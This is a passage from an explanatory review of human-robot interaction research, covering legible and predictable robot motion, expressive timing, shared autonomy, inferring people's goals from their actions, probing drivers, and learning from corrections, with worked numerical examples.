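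Passing conventions can't explain the benefit of signalling a side. The robot and the person passed on the conventional side in 69% of encounters, so a controller might have done well just by following the custom. But encounters followed the custom most often with the destination controller (81%) and with no signal (76%). The fixed-side controller followed it only about half the time and still produced smoother motion than either.

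The adaptive controllers signalled a side and gave way in the same movement, so it is harder to say why people preferred them. Goyal and colleagues estimated that the robot did 23% of the work of avoiding a collision under social momentum, compared with 9% under the destination controller. People may have liked the social momentum robot as much for getting out of their way as for being clear. The researchers suggest varying signalling and adherence to social norms separately. It would also help to include a robot that gives way just as far but too late for anyone to plan around it.

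In the study of distracted pedestrians, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They tried only social momentum, the adaptive side and no signal. Their ratings of the three did not differ significantly, but their movements did. They were on course for a comfortable pass 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with social momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signal. Only social momentum made their walking significantly smoother than no signal.

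Clear motion helped distracted people about as much as attentive ones, although the researchers had expected it to help distracted people more. They suggest that distracted people may respond to movement at the edge of their vision without working out what it means. However, the distracting task occupied people's ears more than their eyes, so the result may not apply to someone reading a message. Both studies also used a slow robot that met one person at a time, and most participants were in their early twenties.

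### Revealing the rest of a plan

When a robot has several jobs to do, people may know its overall goal but not the order in which it will do them. A person helping a robot arm wipe a table knows that the table will end up clean, but she also needs to know where the arm will go next, and after that, so she can work somewhere else.

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan *t*-predictable if an observer who knows the overall goal can infer the rest of the plan from its first *t* actions. With a noisily rational observer, the probability that she predicts the rest correctly is

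$$P(\text{rest}\mid \text{goal, first } t \text{ actions})=\frac{\exp(-\beta\, c(\text{rest}))}{\sum_{\text{rest}'}\exp(-\beta\, c(\text{rest}'))}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the remaining actions, $\beta$ sets how strongly she expects efficiency, and the sum is over every way of finishing the job from that point. The cost of the first actions cancels out, as it did when she inferred the goal of a reach.

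Suppose the arm has three spills to wipe. One is 20 centimetres straight ahead of the hand. The other two are 40 centimetres ahead, one 35 centimetres to the left and the other 35 centimetres to the right. The shortest route starts with the nearest spill and is 130 centimetres long. But once the arm has wiped that spill, left and right are equally good, so the person can only guess which one it will wipe next.

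If the arm starts with the left-hand spill instead, the whole route is 134 centimetres long. After that spill, the arm can finish in 81 centimetres by wiping the nearest spill and then the right-hand one, or in 110 centimetres in the opposite order. With $\beta = 1$ and distances in tens of centimetres, the person gives the shorter order a probability of 95%, so the arm makes the rest of its route almost certain to the person by travelling less than four centimetres further.

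The planner looks for both an ending that is easy to convey and a beginning that conveys it, whereas a legible reach has to end at a particular bottle. Fisac and colleagues point out that the same idea applies to a continuous path. A robot with two passages ahead of it might choose the narrower one, because people can then predict the rest of its route more accurately.

They tested the idea online with 200 people, who watched robots move between five or six targets. After seeing a robot visit zero, one or two targets, participants clicked on the rest in the order they expected the robot to visit them. One robot took the shortest route, while the others made the rest of the plan as clear as possible after one target or after two. The model's predicted chance of success correlated at 0.87 with how often people were right. Participants predicted best when the number of targets they had seen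 the robot visit matched the number the planner had assumed. After two targets, however, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the robots planned for one and for two. The researchers had chosen layouts where they expected the method to help most, so everyday tasks may benefit less.

Planning to be clear at the wrong moment could confuse people. The robot that became clear only after two targets often made two strange moves first. One person who had seen fewer than two of these moves said it "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". Even people who had seen both moves did not prefer it to the robot that became clear after one target. Fisac and colleagues think a planner should balance clarity at several moments instead of maximising it at one.

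In a further test, 14 people used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot around five targets projected on the floor. A larger robot visited the same targets by itself, and each person had to get the small robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets on the larger robot's route before the larger robot reached them. People succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move made the rest of its order clear than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot that made its order clear.

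### Teaching people the robot's objective

Knowing a robot's plan for one situation does not prepare a person to predict what it will do in a new one. A passenger may be surprised when her self-driving car brakes suddenly to merge behind another vehicle, but she would have expected it if she had known how the car weighs safety against speed. Dragan uses the same observer model for these weights as for goals.

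Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, describe the car's objective as a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars, how sharply it accelerates and how much it turns. The weights are $\theta^*$. The method searches for driving situations $E_1,\dots,E_n$ that would best teach a person these weights:

$$\arg\max_{E_1,\dots,E_n} P(\theta^*\mid \xi_{E_1},\dots,\xi_{E_n})$$

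Here $\xi_E$ is the path that scores best on the car's own objective in situation $E$. The car shows people its ordinary driving, since an exaggerated manoeuvre would suggest the wrong weights. It does this in situations that reveal a lot about its objective. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and a pushy one both keep to their lane at the speed limit, but they behave differently when they have to merge and there is another car beside them.

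The best examples to show people depend on how they learn. An exact learner would rule out every objective that a different path would have served better. In a made-up example, a pushy car would merge 10 metres in front of another vehicle, a moderate one 12 metres in front, and a cautious one behind it. An exact learner who saw a gap of 10 metres would know that the car was pushy, but a real passenger could probably rule out only the cautious objective. To teach her the difference between pushy and moderate, the car would need to show her a tighter merge, where a pushy car would still go in front but a moderate one would drop back.

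Huang and colleagues therefore tried five models of an approximate learner. The models differed in whether the learner ruled out an unlikely objective or only considered it less probable, and in how the learner judged whether two paths were alike. The learner could compare the paths' scores on the objective, their distance apart on the road, or only their general strategy, such as merging in front or behind. For each model, the method chose examples from more than 21,000 simulated situations. For an exact learner, it chose only one example, because no other candidate objective would have produced exactly the path it showed.

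The researchers showed these sets of examples to 161 people online, each of whom saw one set. Participants then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and said how confident they were. The best results came from the model of a learner who rules out an objective only if its path would have been visibly far from the one she saw. It did significantly better than the exact model (p = 0.025), though this p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the researchers had first picked that model as the best of the five. Most of the others did little better than the exact model.

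Even the best model's choices did not significantly outperform eight randomly chosen situations. This seems to be because people overgeneralised. If they had seen the car merge in front of someone but never behind, they tended to think it would always merge in front, and they did worse than if they had seen no merging at all. Seeing the relevant strategies made a difference, but the number of examples did not (a correlation of 0.03).

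Huang and colleagues then added examples until people had seen every strategy the car might use. With these added, the best model's examples outperformed the random set, but only barely (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). Random examples that covered every strategy did not outperform it. The evidence for the learner model is modest, but the lesson about coverage is useful. A demonstration drive should show the car both pushing in and holding back.

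### Confidence, weight and failure

Sometimes people know what a robot is doing but not how well it is going. Someone about to take a mug from a robot arm would like to know whether the mug is full, so that she can grip it firmly. If the arm is unsure where to grasp the mug, she may want to hold it out for the robot.

Timing can convey both facts without changing the path. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, first showed 61 people a robot arm carrying a cup at different speeds, with and without pauses, and asked them to describe it in their own words. Many called the motion smooth or jerky, or described the arm as careful or hesitant. When asked what was in the cup, participants most often answered "water" or "nothing".

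The researchers then asked 40 people to rate fast and slow versions of the movement, each with and without a pause. Pausing made the arm seem less confident, less competent, less natural and more negative in disposition, but it did not change how heavy people thought the cup was. Moving faster made the arm seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but had no significant effect on the other three ratings.

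To make a cup look heavy, an arm should move slowly without stopping, although this also makes the arm seem a little unsure. A pause is a stronger sign of doubt than slowness, but it also makes people think the robot is less capable. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the words people chose meant that the arm was hesitant or merely deliberate. They modelled three of the ratings as Bayesian inferences from timing, and the models' predictions correlated strongly with people's answers. A robot could use such a model to choose its timing, although the data came from one arm following one path.

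A robot that fails completely needs to convey what it was trying to do and why it can't. If an arm grasps a cup that is too heavy and then stops, people may not realise that it was trying to lift anything. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the arm keep its hand on the cup and make an "attempt" with the rest of its body, raising its elbow as the hand would have risen if the cup had been lighter. When the robot can't move a shelf it is pushing, its elbow, shoulder and base move towards the shelf while its hand stays in place.

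The planner finds this movement by comparing two arrows for each part of the body. One, $v_1$, shows how that part moves during the attempt, and the other, $v_2$, shows how the hand would have moved if the task had succeeded. The score for each part is

$$\lVert v_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert\,(\cos\alpha)^k$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the arrows. It favours movements that are both large enough to notice and in the right direction, and a higher $k$ puts more emphasis on direction. Imagine that the elbow could either rise 15 centimetres straight up or move 20 centimetres at an angle of 30 degrees to the vertical. With $k=1$, the slanted movement wins by 17.3 to 15. With $k=3$, the value Kwon and colleagues used for their final movements, the vertical one wins by 15 to 13.

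More obvious ways to imitate success worked badly because they copied the mechanics of a successful motion without making the arm look like it was lifting or pushing. When the planner tried to reproduce the changes in joint angles from a successful lift, the elbow went down during a failed one. When each part of the arm imitated its own movement in a successful push, the robot swung to the left.

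In a user study, people identified both the task and the cause of the failure significantly better when the arm made these attempts than when it just repeated the failed action. They also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again. The method applies only when the hand gets stuck on its way to a known position, so it could not show, for example, that a robot had failed to recognise the cup. The attempts are also only loosely implicit communication, because lifting the elbow does not help to lift the cup.

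### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

In *shared autonomy*, a person's commands and the robot's assistance jointly control one robot. Somebody with a motor impairment might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot works out what she is reaching for and helps her get there. She needs to know which goal the robot has inferred from her commands, since it has no goal of its own. She can let go of the joystick if it has guessed correctly, but needs to correct it early if it hasn't.

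Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legible motion to this problem. Planning a whole path in advance would not work, because the user may change direction at any moment. Their robot instead evaluates one small action at a time:

$$L(a)=\log \pi(a\mid\theta^*)-\log\max_{\theta\neq\theta^*}\pi(a\mid\theta)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the goal the robot estimates to be most likely, and $\pi(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a person pursuing goal $\theta$ would choose action $a$. The score is high if the action is likely for a person pursuing $\theta^*$ but unlikely for one pursuing the goal most easily confused with it. The robot multiplies this score by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to a score for getting close to the goal.

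Suppose the user wants the right-hand bottle of the two on the table, and the robot has guessed this. If one unit of progress changes the odds by the same factor as before, a ten-centimetre step straight towards that bottle is only 1.2 times as likely if the goal is that bottle as if it is the other. A step of the same length aimed 30 degrees further to the right is 1.56 times as likely, but it brings the hand 8.5 centimetres closer to the bottle instead of 10. With $\lambda=1$, the gain in clarity outweighs the lost progress, so the robot takes the clearer step.

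The system also adjusts how much control the user and the robot each have. The user's commands normally count for 60% of the movement. Once the robot is more than 60% sure of the goal, the user's share falls towards a minimum of 20% as the robot becomes more confident and the hand gets closer to the object. If the user lets go, the robot takes over completely. Liu and colleagues present this as a way for users to feel how sure the robot is, but they did not test that claim. They used the same rule in every condition and never asked participants how confident the robot seemed. The rule also gives the robot its smallest share at the start of a reach, when a clear signal would save the user the most effort.

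Twenty people tried the system in a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked them whether the robot had understood and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on clarity (λ) | Thought the robot had understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Intuitiveness (out of 10) | Collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
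| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

Without the clarity score, people were barely better than chance at naming the target. Raising the score's weight from 5 to 10 made the robot seem more intuitive but not a better partner, and some people found it too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a joystick to make a real robot arm reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. With the clearer motion, they pushed the joystick 27% less on average and rated the robot more intuitive (8.25, up from 5.08), but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The extra time is reasonable for somebody who finds the joystick tiring, though perhaps not for a worker with hundreds of boxes to move.

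Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Clear motion should help the user notice the mistake. But close to the object, her commands could count for only 20% of the movement, leaving 80% to the robot's push towards the wrong box. It would be safer for the robot to hand back control as soon as she steered against it, without waiting for its confidence to fall.

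The table matches the situations in these studies with the fact people need and a movement that conveys it.

| Situation | What people need to know | Movement that conveys it |
|---|---|---|
| An arm reaches for one of several objects | Which object it will take | A path that bends away from the alternatives |
| A robot meets someone in a corridor | Which side it will pass on | An early move to one side that adapts to the person's own course |
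| A robot has several jobs to do in any order | The order of the remaining jobs | A first step that leaves only one sensible way to continue |
| A passenger is new to a self-driving car | How it weighs safety against speed | Ordinary driving in revealing situations that cover every strategy |
| An arm hands over a heavy object | How heavy it is | Slow motion without pauses |
| An arm is unsure what to do | That it is unsure | A pause, which also makes it look less competent |
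| An arm cannot move an object | What it is trying to do and why it can't | The hand stays on the object while the elbow or body moves as the hand would have |
| A robot helps a user to steer it | Which goal it has inferred | Small steps that suit that goal but not the closest alternative |

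## Inferring what a person wants from what they do

People's actions give a robot evidence of what they want, whether they are steering a robot arm, clearing a table beside the robot or driving in the next lane. For example, a robot arm has to infer which bottle its user wants from her joystick movements before it can show her its guess. A robot can make these inferences with much the same model that it uses to predict how people interpret its own movements.

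### Actions as evidence of preferences

Dragan assumes that people are noisily rational, so a person's actions become exponentially more likely the better they serve her preferences:

$$P(u_H\mid x^0,u_R,\theta_H)\propto \exp\big(R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H;\theta_H)\big)$$

Here $x^0$ is the situation at the start, and $R_H$ is the total reward that her actions $u_H$ and the robot's actions $u_R$ bring her, given her hidden preferences $\theta_H$. When the robot has seen her act, it updates its belief $b$ with Bayes' rule:

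$$b'(\theta_H)\propto b(\theta_H)\,P(u_H\mid x^0,u_R,\theta_H)$$

When the robot has watched her demonstrate a whole task, this update is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

Suppose a person carries a full glass across a table with a laptop on it (the numbers are invented). The direct route is 100 centimetres long and passes over the laptop, while the way round is 130 centimetres. She loses one unit of reward for every ten centimetres, and a further $w$ units if she passes over the laptop. If she doesn't care about the laptop, $w$ is 0 and she goes round 5% of the time. If $w$ is 6, she goes round 95% of the time. A robot that considered these two values equally likely would be 95% sure that $w$ was 6 after seeing her go round once.

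The same detour would hardly help the robot tell whether $w$ was 6 or 20, because she would almost certainly go round in either case. The robot would need to see her choose when the detour was much longer. If it added a metre, she would take it less than 2% of the time if $w$ were 6, and almost always if $w$ were 20. How much a robot can learn about someone's preferences therefore depends on the choices she faces.

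Dragan thinks robots should infer people's preferences from their actions because people are bad at writing those preferences down. She mentions King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. She thinks a robot that exists to help someone should be uncertain about its objective and treat that person's actions as evidence of what the objective should be.

### Recognising a goal from part of a movement

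A robot working beside someone can't wait for a complete demonstration. If it has seen her actions only up to time $t$, it has to add up the probabilities of all the ways she might continue:

$$P(u_H^{0:t}\mid x^0,u_R,\theta_H)=\int P(u_H\mid x^0,u_R,\theta_H)\,du_H^{t+1:T}$$

To infer which object a person is reaching for, the robot can use the same approximation as the observer model. It compares how much progress her hand has made towards each object.

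Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, update the belief one step at a time. If the person is at $h_k$ and her goal is $g$, the probability that she moves next to $h_{k+1}$ is

$$P(h_{k+1}\mid g,h_k)\propto \exp\big(\beta V_g(h_{k+1})\big)$$

In this formula, $V_g$ is a value that rises as she gets closer to $g$, unlike the cost-to-go, which falls. A higher $\beta$ means the robot expects her to move more directly. The value also rises more steeply near the goal, so a step straight towards a nearby goal is stronger evidence than an equally direct step towards a distant one. The robot multiplies these probabilities as she moves and acts on whichever goal is currently most likely.

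To test whether this helps people, Liu and colleagues had them work with a virtual robot on a route-planning problem. Each round began with five or six tasks scattered over a screen. Either partner could complete some of the tasks alone, but the others needed both, and whoever arrived first had to wait. The robot worked out the fastest way to divide the tasks and the best order for each partner, but it couldn't discuss this plan with the person.

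Each participant worked with three robots. The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the person's actions made that plan impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task, and the predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. The predictive robot inferred the person's goal from their movement for half of the participants and received it directly from the program for the other half.

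The researchers recruited 234 people online, excluded 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error, and analysed the data of the remaining 196. Each person played 45 rounds. The table shows times and ratings as differences from the reactive robot, and the ratings come from a seven-point scale.

| Robot | Time per round | Rating | How often both partners went for the same single-person task |
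|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.52 seconds slower | 0.72 lower | 18.1% |
| Reactive | – | – | 14.6% |
| Predictive, inferring the goal | 0.47 seconds faster | 0.91 higher | 8.6% |
| Predictive, told the goal | 0.69 seconds faster | 1.44 higher | 1.5% |

The robot that had to infer the goal inferred the wrong one 27% of the time, and up to 41% of the time in the hardest layout. Even so, it saved about two thirds as much time as the robot that was given the goal. Wrong guesses wasted little time in this task because the robot could turn round a moment later. A robot arm that had already picked up the wrong bottle would waste more.

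The robot inferred participants' goals from movement that the program generated. When a participant clicked on a task, the program moved their character along a curve that at first swung to one side, so that the robot would sometimes guess wrong. The study therefore shows that adapting early is worthwhile when about three quarters of the robot's guesses are right, but it didn't test whether the formula would be this accurate with real hand movements. Liu and colleagues also point out that people don't always want a robot to adapt. Earlier research found that in factory work with a schedule fixed in advance, people preferred the robot to lead and give instructions.

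### Acting to provoke a reaction

Sometimes a robot learns nothing by watching. On an open motorway, an attentive driver and one looking at a phone may both hold their lane and speed. A self-driving car needs to know whether a driver is paying attention before it moves in front of them. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) let the car find out by probing, which means acting in a way that different people will react to differently.

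The car's planner measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief:

$$H(b)=-\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The information gain of an action is the expected drop in entropy after the planner observes the person's reaction. To calculate it, the planner predicts how each type of driver would respond, updates its belief for each response, and averages the drop in entropy over the responses.

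Suppose, using invented numbers, that when a robot car nudges towards a driver's lane, attentive drivers brake with probability 0.9 and distracted drivers with probability 0.2. The car initially assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted.

| Reaction to the nudge | Probability of this reaction | Belief that the driver is attentive | Remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
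| Brakes | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.68 bits |
| Doesn't brake | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.50 bits |

The average remaining entropy is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits, so the expected information gain is about 0.40 bits. If the car stayed in the middle of its lane, both types of driver would carry on as before, and the car would gain no information.

The car has less reason to probe as it becomes more certain. If it already assigned a 95% probability to the driver being attentive, the same nudge would yield only 0.09 bits of information on average.

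A car that cared only about information would nudge other drivers all day, so Sadigh and colleagues add the ordinary driving reward, which includes avoiding collisions:

$$r=H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1})+\lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much driving well counts compared with learning about the other driver. Suppose the nudge lowers the weighted driving reward by 0.3. The car would then nudge at even odds, because the expected information gain of 0.40 outweighs that loss, but not when it is already 95% sure.

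A planner that could solve the whole problem would not need separate rewards for gaining information or being understood. Solving the whole problem isn't feasible, so the researchers rewarded information separately and chose $\lambda$ by experiment. The drawback is that this rewards the car for reducing any uncertainty, even about things that don't affect what it does next.

### Probing drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three situations in a driving simulator. The car could nudge into the lane of a driver beside it on a motorway, brake in front of a driver behind it, or creep into a junction that another driver was approaching. A comparison car only avoided collisions and updated its belief from what it happened to observe.

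To predict reactions, the researchers first used inverse reinforcement learning on recorded driving to build a general model of a driver. They then made the distracted version by hand, lowering the weight the model gives to avoiding collisions. Strictly speaking, this describes someone who has seen the danger and isn't very concerned about it. The model may get the reaction to a nudge about right, but it would fail to predict a distracted driver looking up and braking hard.

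Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both versions of the car, its estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was distracted. The probing car's estimates were significantly more accurate in both cases. The test statistics run into the thousands, which is hardly possible with eight people unless the analysis counted many moments of each drive separately, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. A later journal article on the same project, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that probing also made driving more efficient.

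When the probing car's estimate began to shift towards the driver being distracted, it backed off by returning to its own lane, braking less sharply, or reversing out of the junction. Backing off matters because the car detects distraction from the driver's failure to react, and by then it is already in her way. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) directly limits this risk. Its planner probes whether another driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative during a merge, but must keep the average loss in the worst cases below a set level.

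Sadigh and colleagues didn't ask whether drivers minded the probing, but they acknowledge that people might not like it and that it could change what the car is trying to measure, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a related problem about cars that talk to their own drivers. A car that explains a manoeuvre or prepares the driver to take over helps shape the behaviour it then observes. Established findings about how to read a driver's attention depend on how the observed behaviour came about, so they may not apply in this case.

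### Leading people to a revealing choice

A probe doesn't have to get in anyone's way. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for what they call critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each one, a set of ways in which a person might pursue it. It then scores each state $s$ by how much the predictions disagree:

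$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{g}(\cdot\mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the person's next action if the goal is $g$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The robot looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that leads towards a high-scoring state while still making progress on its task.

In the cooperative test, a person and a robot take turns working on one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. A salad and a stew both need kale, so fetching it reveals little, but putting it in a bowl or a pan shows which of the two the person wants. The robot therefore does the jobs that many recipes share. Neither can repeat a job that has already been done, so the person soon has only revealing jobs left.

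The researchers compared this robot with three others in simulation. The first maximised information gain with a version of Sadigh and colleagues' method. The second looked for critical decision points without considering earlier actions. The third used Bayesian Delegation, in which a robot infers its partner's task and acts on the most likely answer without trying to provoke a reaction. With no wasted steps, a meal took 18.7 steps on average.

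| Robot's method | Extra steps per meal |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

According to Ghose and colleagues, the information-gain robot did badly because it chose whichever action would narrow down the recipes fastest, even if it was a step towards the wrong one. In a demonstration with a real robot, it fetched an onion for a smoothie. The comparison is only weak evidence against probing in traffic, where the method comes from, because a car that has misjudged a driver can move back into its lane, while the kitchen robot can't recover a wasted turn. But the result does show the advantage of a probe that is useful in itself. For example, if the dish is either oatmeal or stew, the robot doesn't waste a turn by fetching water.

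The competitive test was a game of hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, in which a person controlled the hider. The hider followed one of several secret routes and took evasive action if it saw the seeker. A seeker that just gave chase learned little about the route, because it kept triggering the same evasive action whichever route the hider was on. The new seeker showed itself long enough to drive the hider towards a place where the routes diverged, then moved out of sight and watched which one the hider took. In a laboratory version, it needed 27 time steps on average to catch the hider. A seeker that searched at random needed 39 more, and one that gave chase needed 24 more.

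These experiments provide less evidence from people than the driving study. Simulated people played the cook and the hider in the main comparisons, and one of the researchers played these roles in the trials with real robots. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe models that generated the training data for the robot's goal predictor, whereas real cooks make mistakes and invent recipes. A real hider who recognised the trick might also take a misleading turn on purpose.

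### When people know that the robot is learning

So far the person has acted as if nobody were drawing conclusions from what she did. A hider who knows better will try to mislead the robot, and a partner who knows better will try to help it. Dragan compares the helpful partner to a gymnastics coach, who simplifies and exaggerates movements that she would perform quite differently in a competition. An expert maximises her own reward:

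$$u_H^{\text{expert}}=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H;\theta_H^*)$$

A teacher maximises the probability that the robot will infer her true preferences $\theta_H^*$:

$$u_H^{\text{teacher}}=\arg\max_{u_H} P(\theta_H^*\mid x^0,u_R,u_H)$$

In Dragan's example, two places have a high reward. An expert goes straight to the nearer one, so a robot watching her may never discover that the other is just as good. A teacher visits both to show the robot where the rewards are, much as a robot bends its reach to make its goal clear to a person.

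In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only watches an expert. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, instead describes a game in which the person and the robot both want to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives her a reason to teach the robot. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, a 2017 paper by Fisac and colleagues, extends this idea. In it, the person is pedagogic, meaning that she chooses actions for what the robot will conclude from them, and the robot is pragmatic, meaning that it takes this into account when interpreting her actions.

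A pragmatic robot can learn more from a single action. In an invented example, such a robot is trying to work out where the person at a table wants the empty bottles to go. One crate is on her left and another, slightly further away, is on her right. Either she wants all the bottles in the left-hand crate or she doesn't mind which crate they go in, and the robot treats these two possibilities as equally likely.

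| What she wants | Uses the left-hand crate when just working | Uses the left-hand crate when teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Only the left-hand crate | 95% | 95% |
| Either crate | 70% | 10% |

If she doesn't mind which crate the bottle goes in and is just working, she will usually use the left-hand one because it is nearer. If she doesn't mind but is teaching, she will deliberately use the right-hand one. Now she puts a bottle in the left-hand crate. A robot that thinks she is just working becomes 58% sure that she wants only that crate. A robot that thinks she is teaching becomes 90% sure, because a teacher who didn't mind would probably have used the right-hand crate.

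If she was just tidying up and didn't mind where the bottles went, the second robot would be badly wrong 70% of the time and would then needlessly carry every bottle to the left. Milli and Dragan (2019) showed that a robot that assumes it is being taught can misread someone who isn't teaching.

The opposite mistake, taking teaching for ordinary work, is milder in this example. If she is teaching and uses the right-hand crate, a robot that thinks she is just working still becomes 86% sure that she doesn't mind, compared with 95% for a robot that knows she is teaching. Based on these numbers, assuming that people are just working is the safer choice when a designer can't tell whether they will teach. A robot could also consider both possibilities and update their probabilities as it sees more of her actions.

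### Corrections and orders

People also reveal their preferences when they stop a robot from doing something. Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a glass over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm onto a longer path around it. A traditional controller would treat her push as a disturbance, give way and then return to its planned path, so she would have to push the arm again for the next glass.

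A robot can instead treat the push as a choice between two paths. With the earlier numbers, she would send the arm 30 centimetres out of its way 95% of the time if the laptop mattered to her ($w = 6$), and 5% of the time if it didn't. So one push would change the robot's belief as much as seeing her walk round the laptop herself, and the robot could carry the remaining glasses the long way without further help. Dragan reports that an arm that learned from pushes in real time did the task as desired with less intervention.

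The example is simple because the two paths differ in only one way. A real push might move the arm away from the laptop, closer to the person and nearer the table top at once, and the robot would have to work out which of these changes she wanted. People also push imprecisely, and they may leave a small fault because correcting it isn't worth the effort. Dragan notes that each kind of guidance needs its own model of how people produce it.

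Dragan and her collaborators extended the idea to instructions. A designer who writes an objective for a robot has particular situations in mind. If she pictured an empty table when she told the arm to take the shortest path, her instruction is good evidence of what she wants when the table is empty, but poor evidence of what she wants when there is a laptop on it. A robot that interprets its objective this way remains uncertain about what the designer wants in situations she didn't consider. The researchers found that this reduced harmful side effects.

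An order to shut down is also evidence of a person's goals, since people seldom stop a robot that is doing what they want. The group proved that a robot that treats such orders as information about its objective has a positive incentive to accept them. This result depends on the robot being uncertain about its objective. If it already assigned a probability of 1 to one objective, no order would change that belief under Bayes' rule.

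### When people change their minds

All these methods assume that the person wants the same thing throughout. Baker and colleagues found that people watching an animated circle allowed for the possibility that its goal had changed. A robot that doesn't allow for this can stay wrong about a person's goal long after it changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts by treating a person as equally likely to want a smoothie or a parfait. She takes four steps towards a smoothie, each three times as likely if she wants a smoothie as if she wants a parfait, so the robot puts the odds at 81 to 1 in favour of the smoothie. She then changes her mind and takes three steps towards a parfait, each of which is equally strong evidence for the parfait. The robot still gives the parfait a probability of only 25%.

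One remedy is to assume a small chance of a change before every step. Before using the new evidence, the robot then moves a little probability from each goal to the others:

$$b_t(g)\propto P(a_t\mid g)\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b_{t-1}(g')$$

Here $a_t$ is the latest action, and $P(g\mid g')$ is the chance that someone pursuing $g'$ has switched to $g$. If that chance is 5%, the probability that the goal is the parfait after the same three steps is 74%. But allowing for switches means the robot can never become completely sure of a goal that hasn't changed. It also gradually discounts old steps that still matter, such as fetching yogurt for a smoothie when the yogurt is just as useful in a parfait.

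Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, try to keep the person's earlier actions that still fit her new goal. Their robot tracks several subsets of her past actions and checks whether at least one belongs to a recipe it knows. If none does, it infers that she has changed her goal. It then drops her most specialised actions first, because they are the least likely to be useful for the new recipe, and stops when the rest fit at least one recipe. The robot then does tasks that are useful for many of the recipes still possible, so that her next action reveals more about her goal.

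In tests on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, simulated people switched from the first recipe to the second at a random moment. The method recognised the new goal sooner and wasted fewer steps than one that allows for a change before every step but looks only at recent actions. It also did better when the simulated people made a mistake in 10% of their steps. In a demonstration with a real robot, a researcher switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. Using the new method, the robot recognised the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, whereas with the comparison method it did not do so until the last step.

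The simulated people changed their minds only once, and always to another recipe on the robot's list. If someone began to improvise, their actions would fit no known recipe, and the robot would search its list for a new goal that wasn't there. Recognising the actions was also easier than it would be in an ordinary kitchen, because the researcher described each step aloud and the robot matched those words to its list of actions.

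## Planning when the robot's actions change the person's behaviour

People often change what they do in response to a robot's actions. When a car starts to pull into a driver's lane, she brakes. A planner that modelled her speed as constant would predict a crash and never attempt the merge. The probing cars used reactions like this to gain information, but a robot can also use them to complete its own task.

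### Three models of the person

To plan for a person's reactions, a robot needs a model of how the person chooses actions. Solving the full two-player game isn't feasible, so Dragan describes three simpler models.

In the simplest model, the person is a perfect collaborator who has the same reward as the robot, knows what it is, and always does her part of the best joint plan. The robot can therefore plan for both of them as if it controlled her actions too. Nobody behaves like this for long, but the robot can correct much of the error by replanning after every step, as the reactive robot did in the route-planning study.

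A second model keeps the shared reward but makes the person short-sighted. At each moment $t$, she does whatever looks best right now, given what the robot is doing:

$$u_H^{t}(u_R^{t})=\arg\max_{u_H^{t}} r_R(x^{t},u_R^{t},u_H^{t})$$

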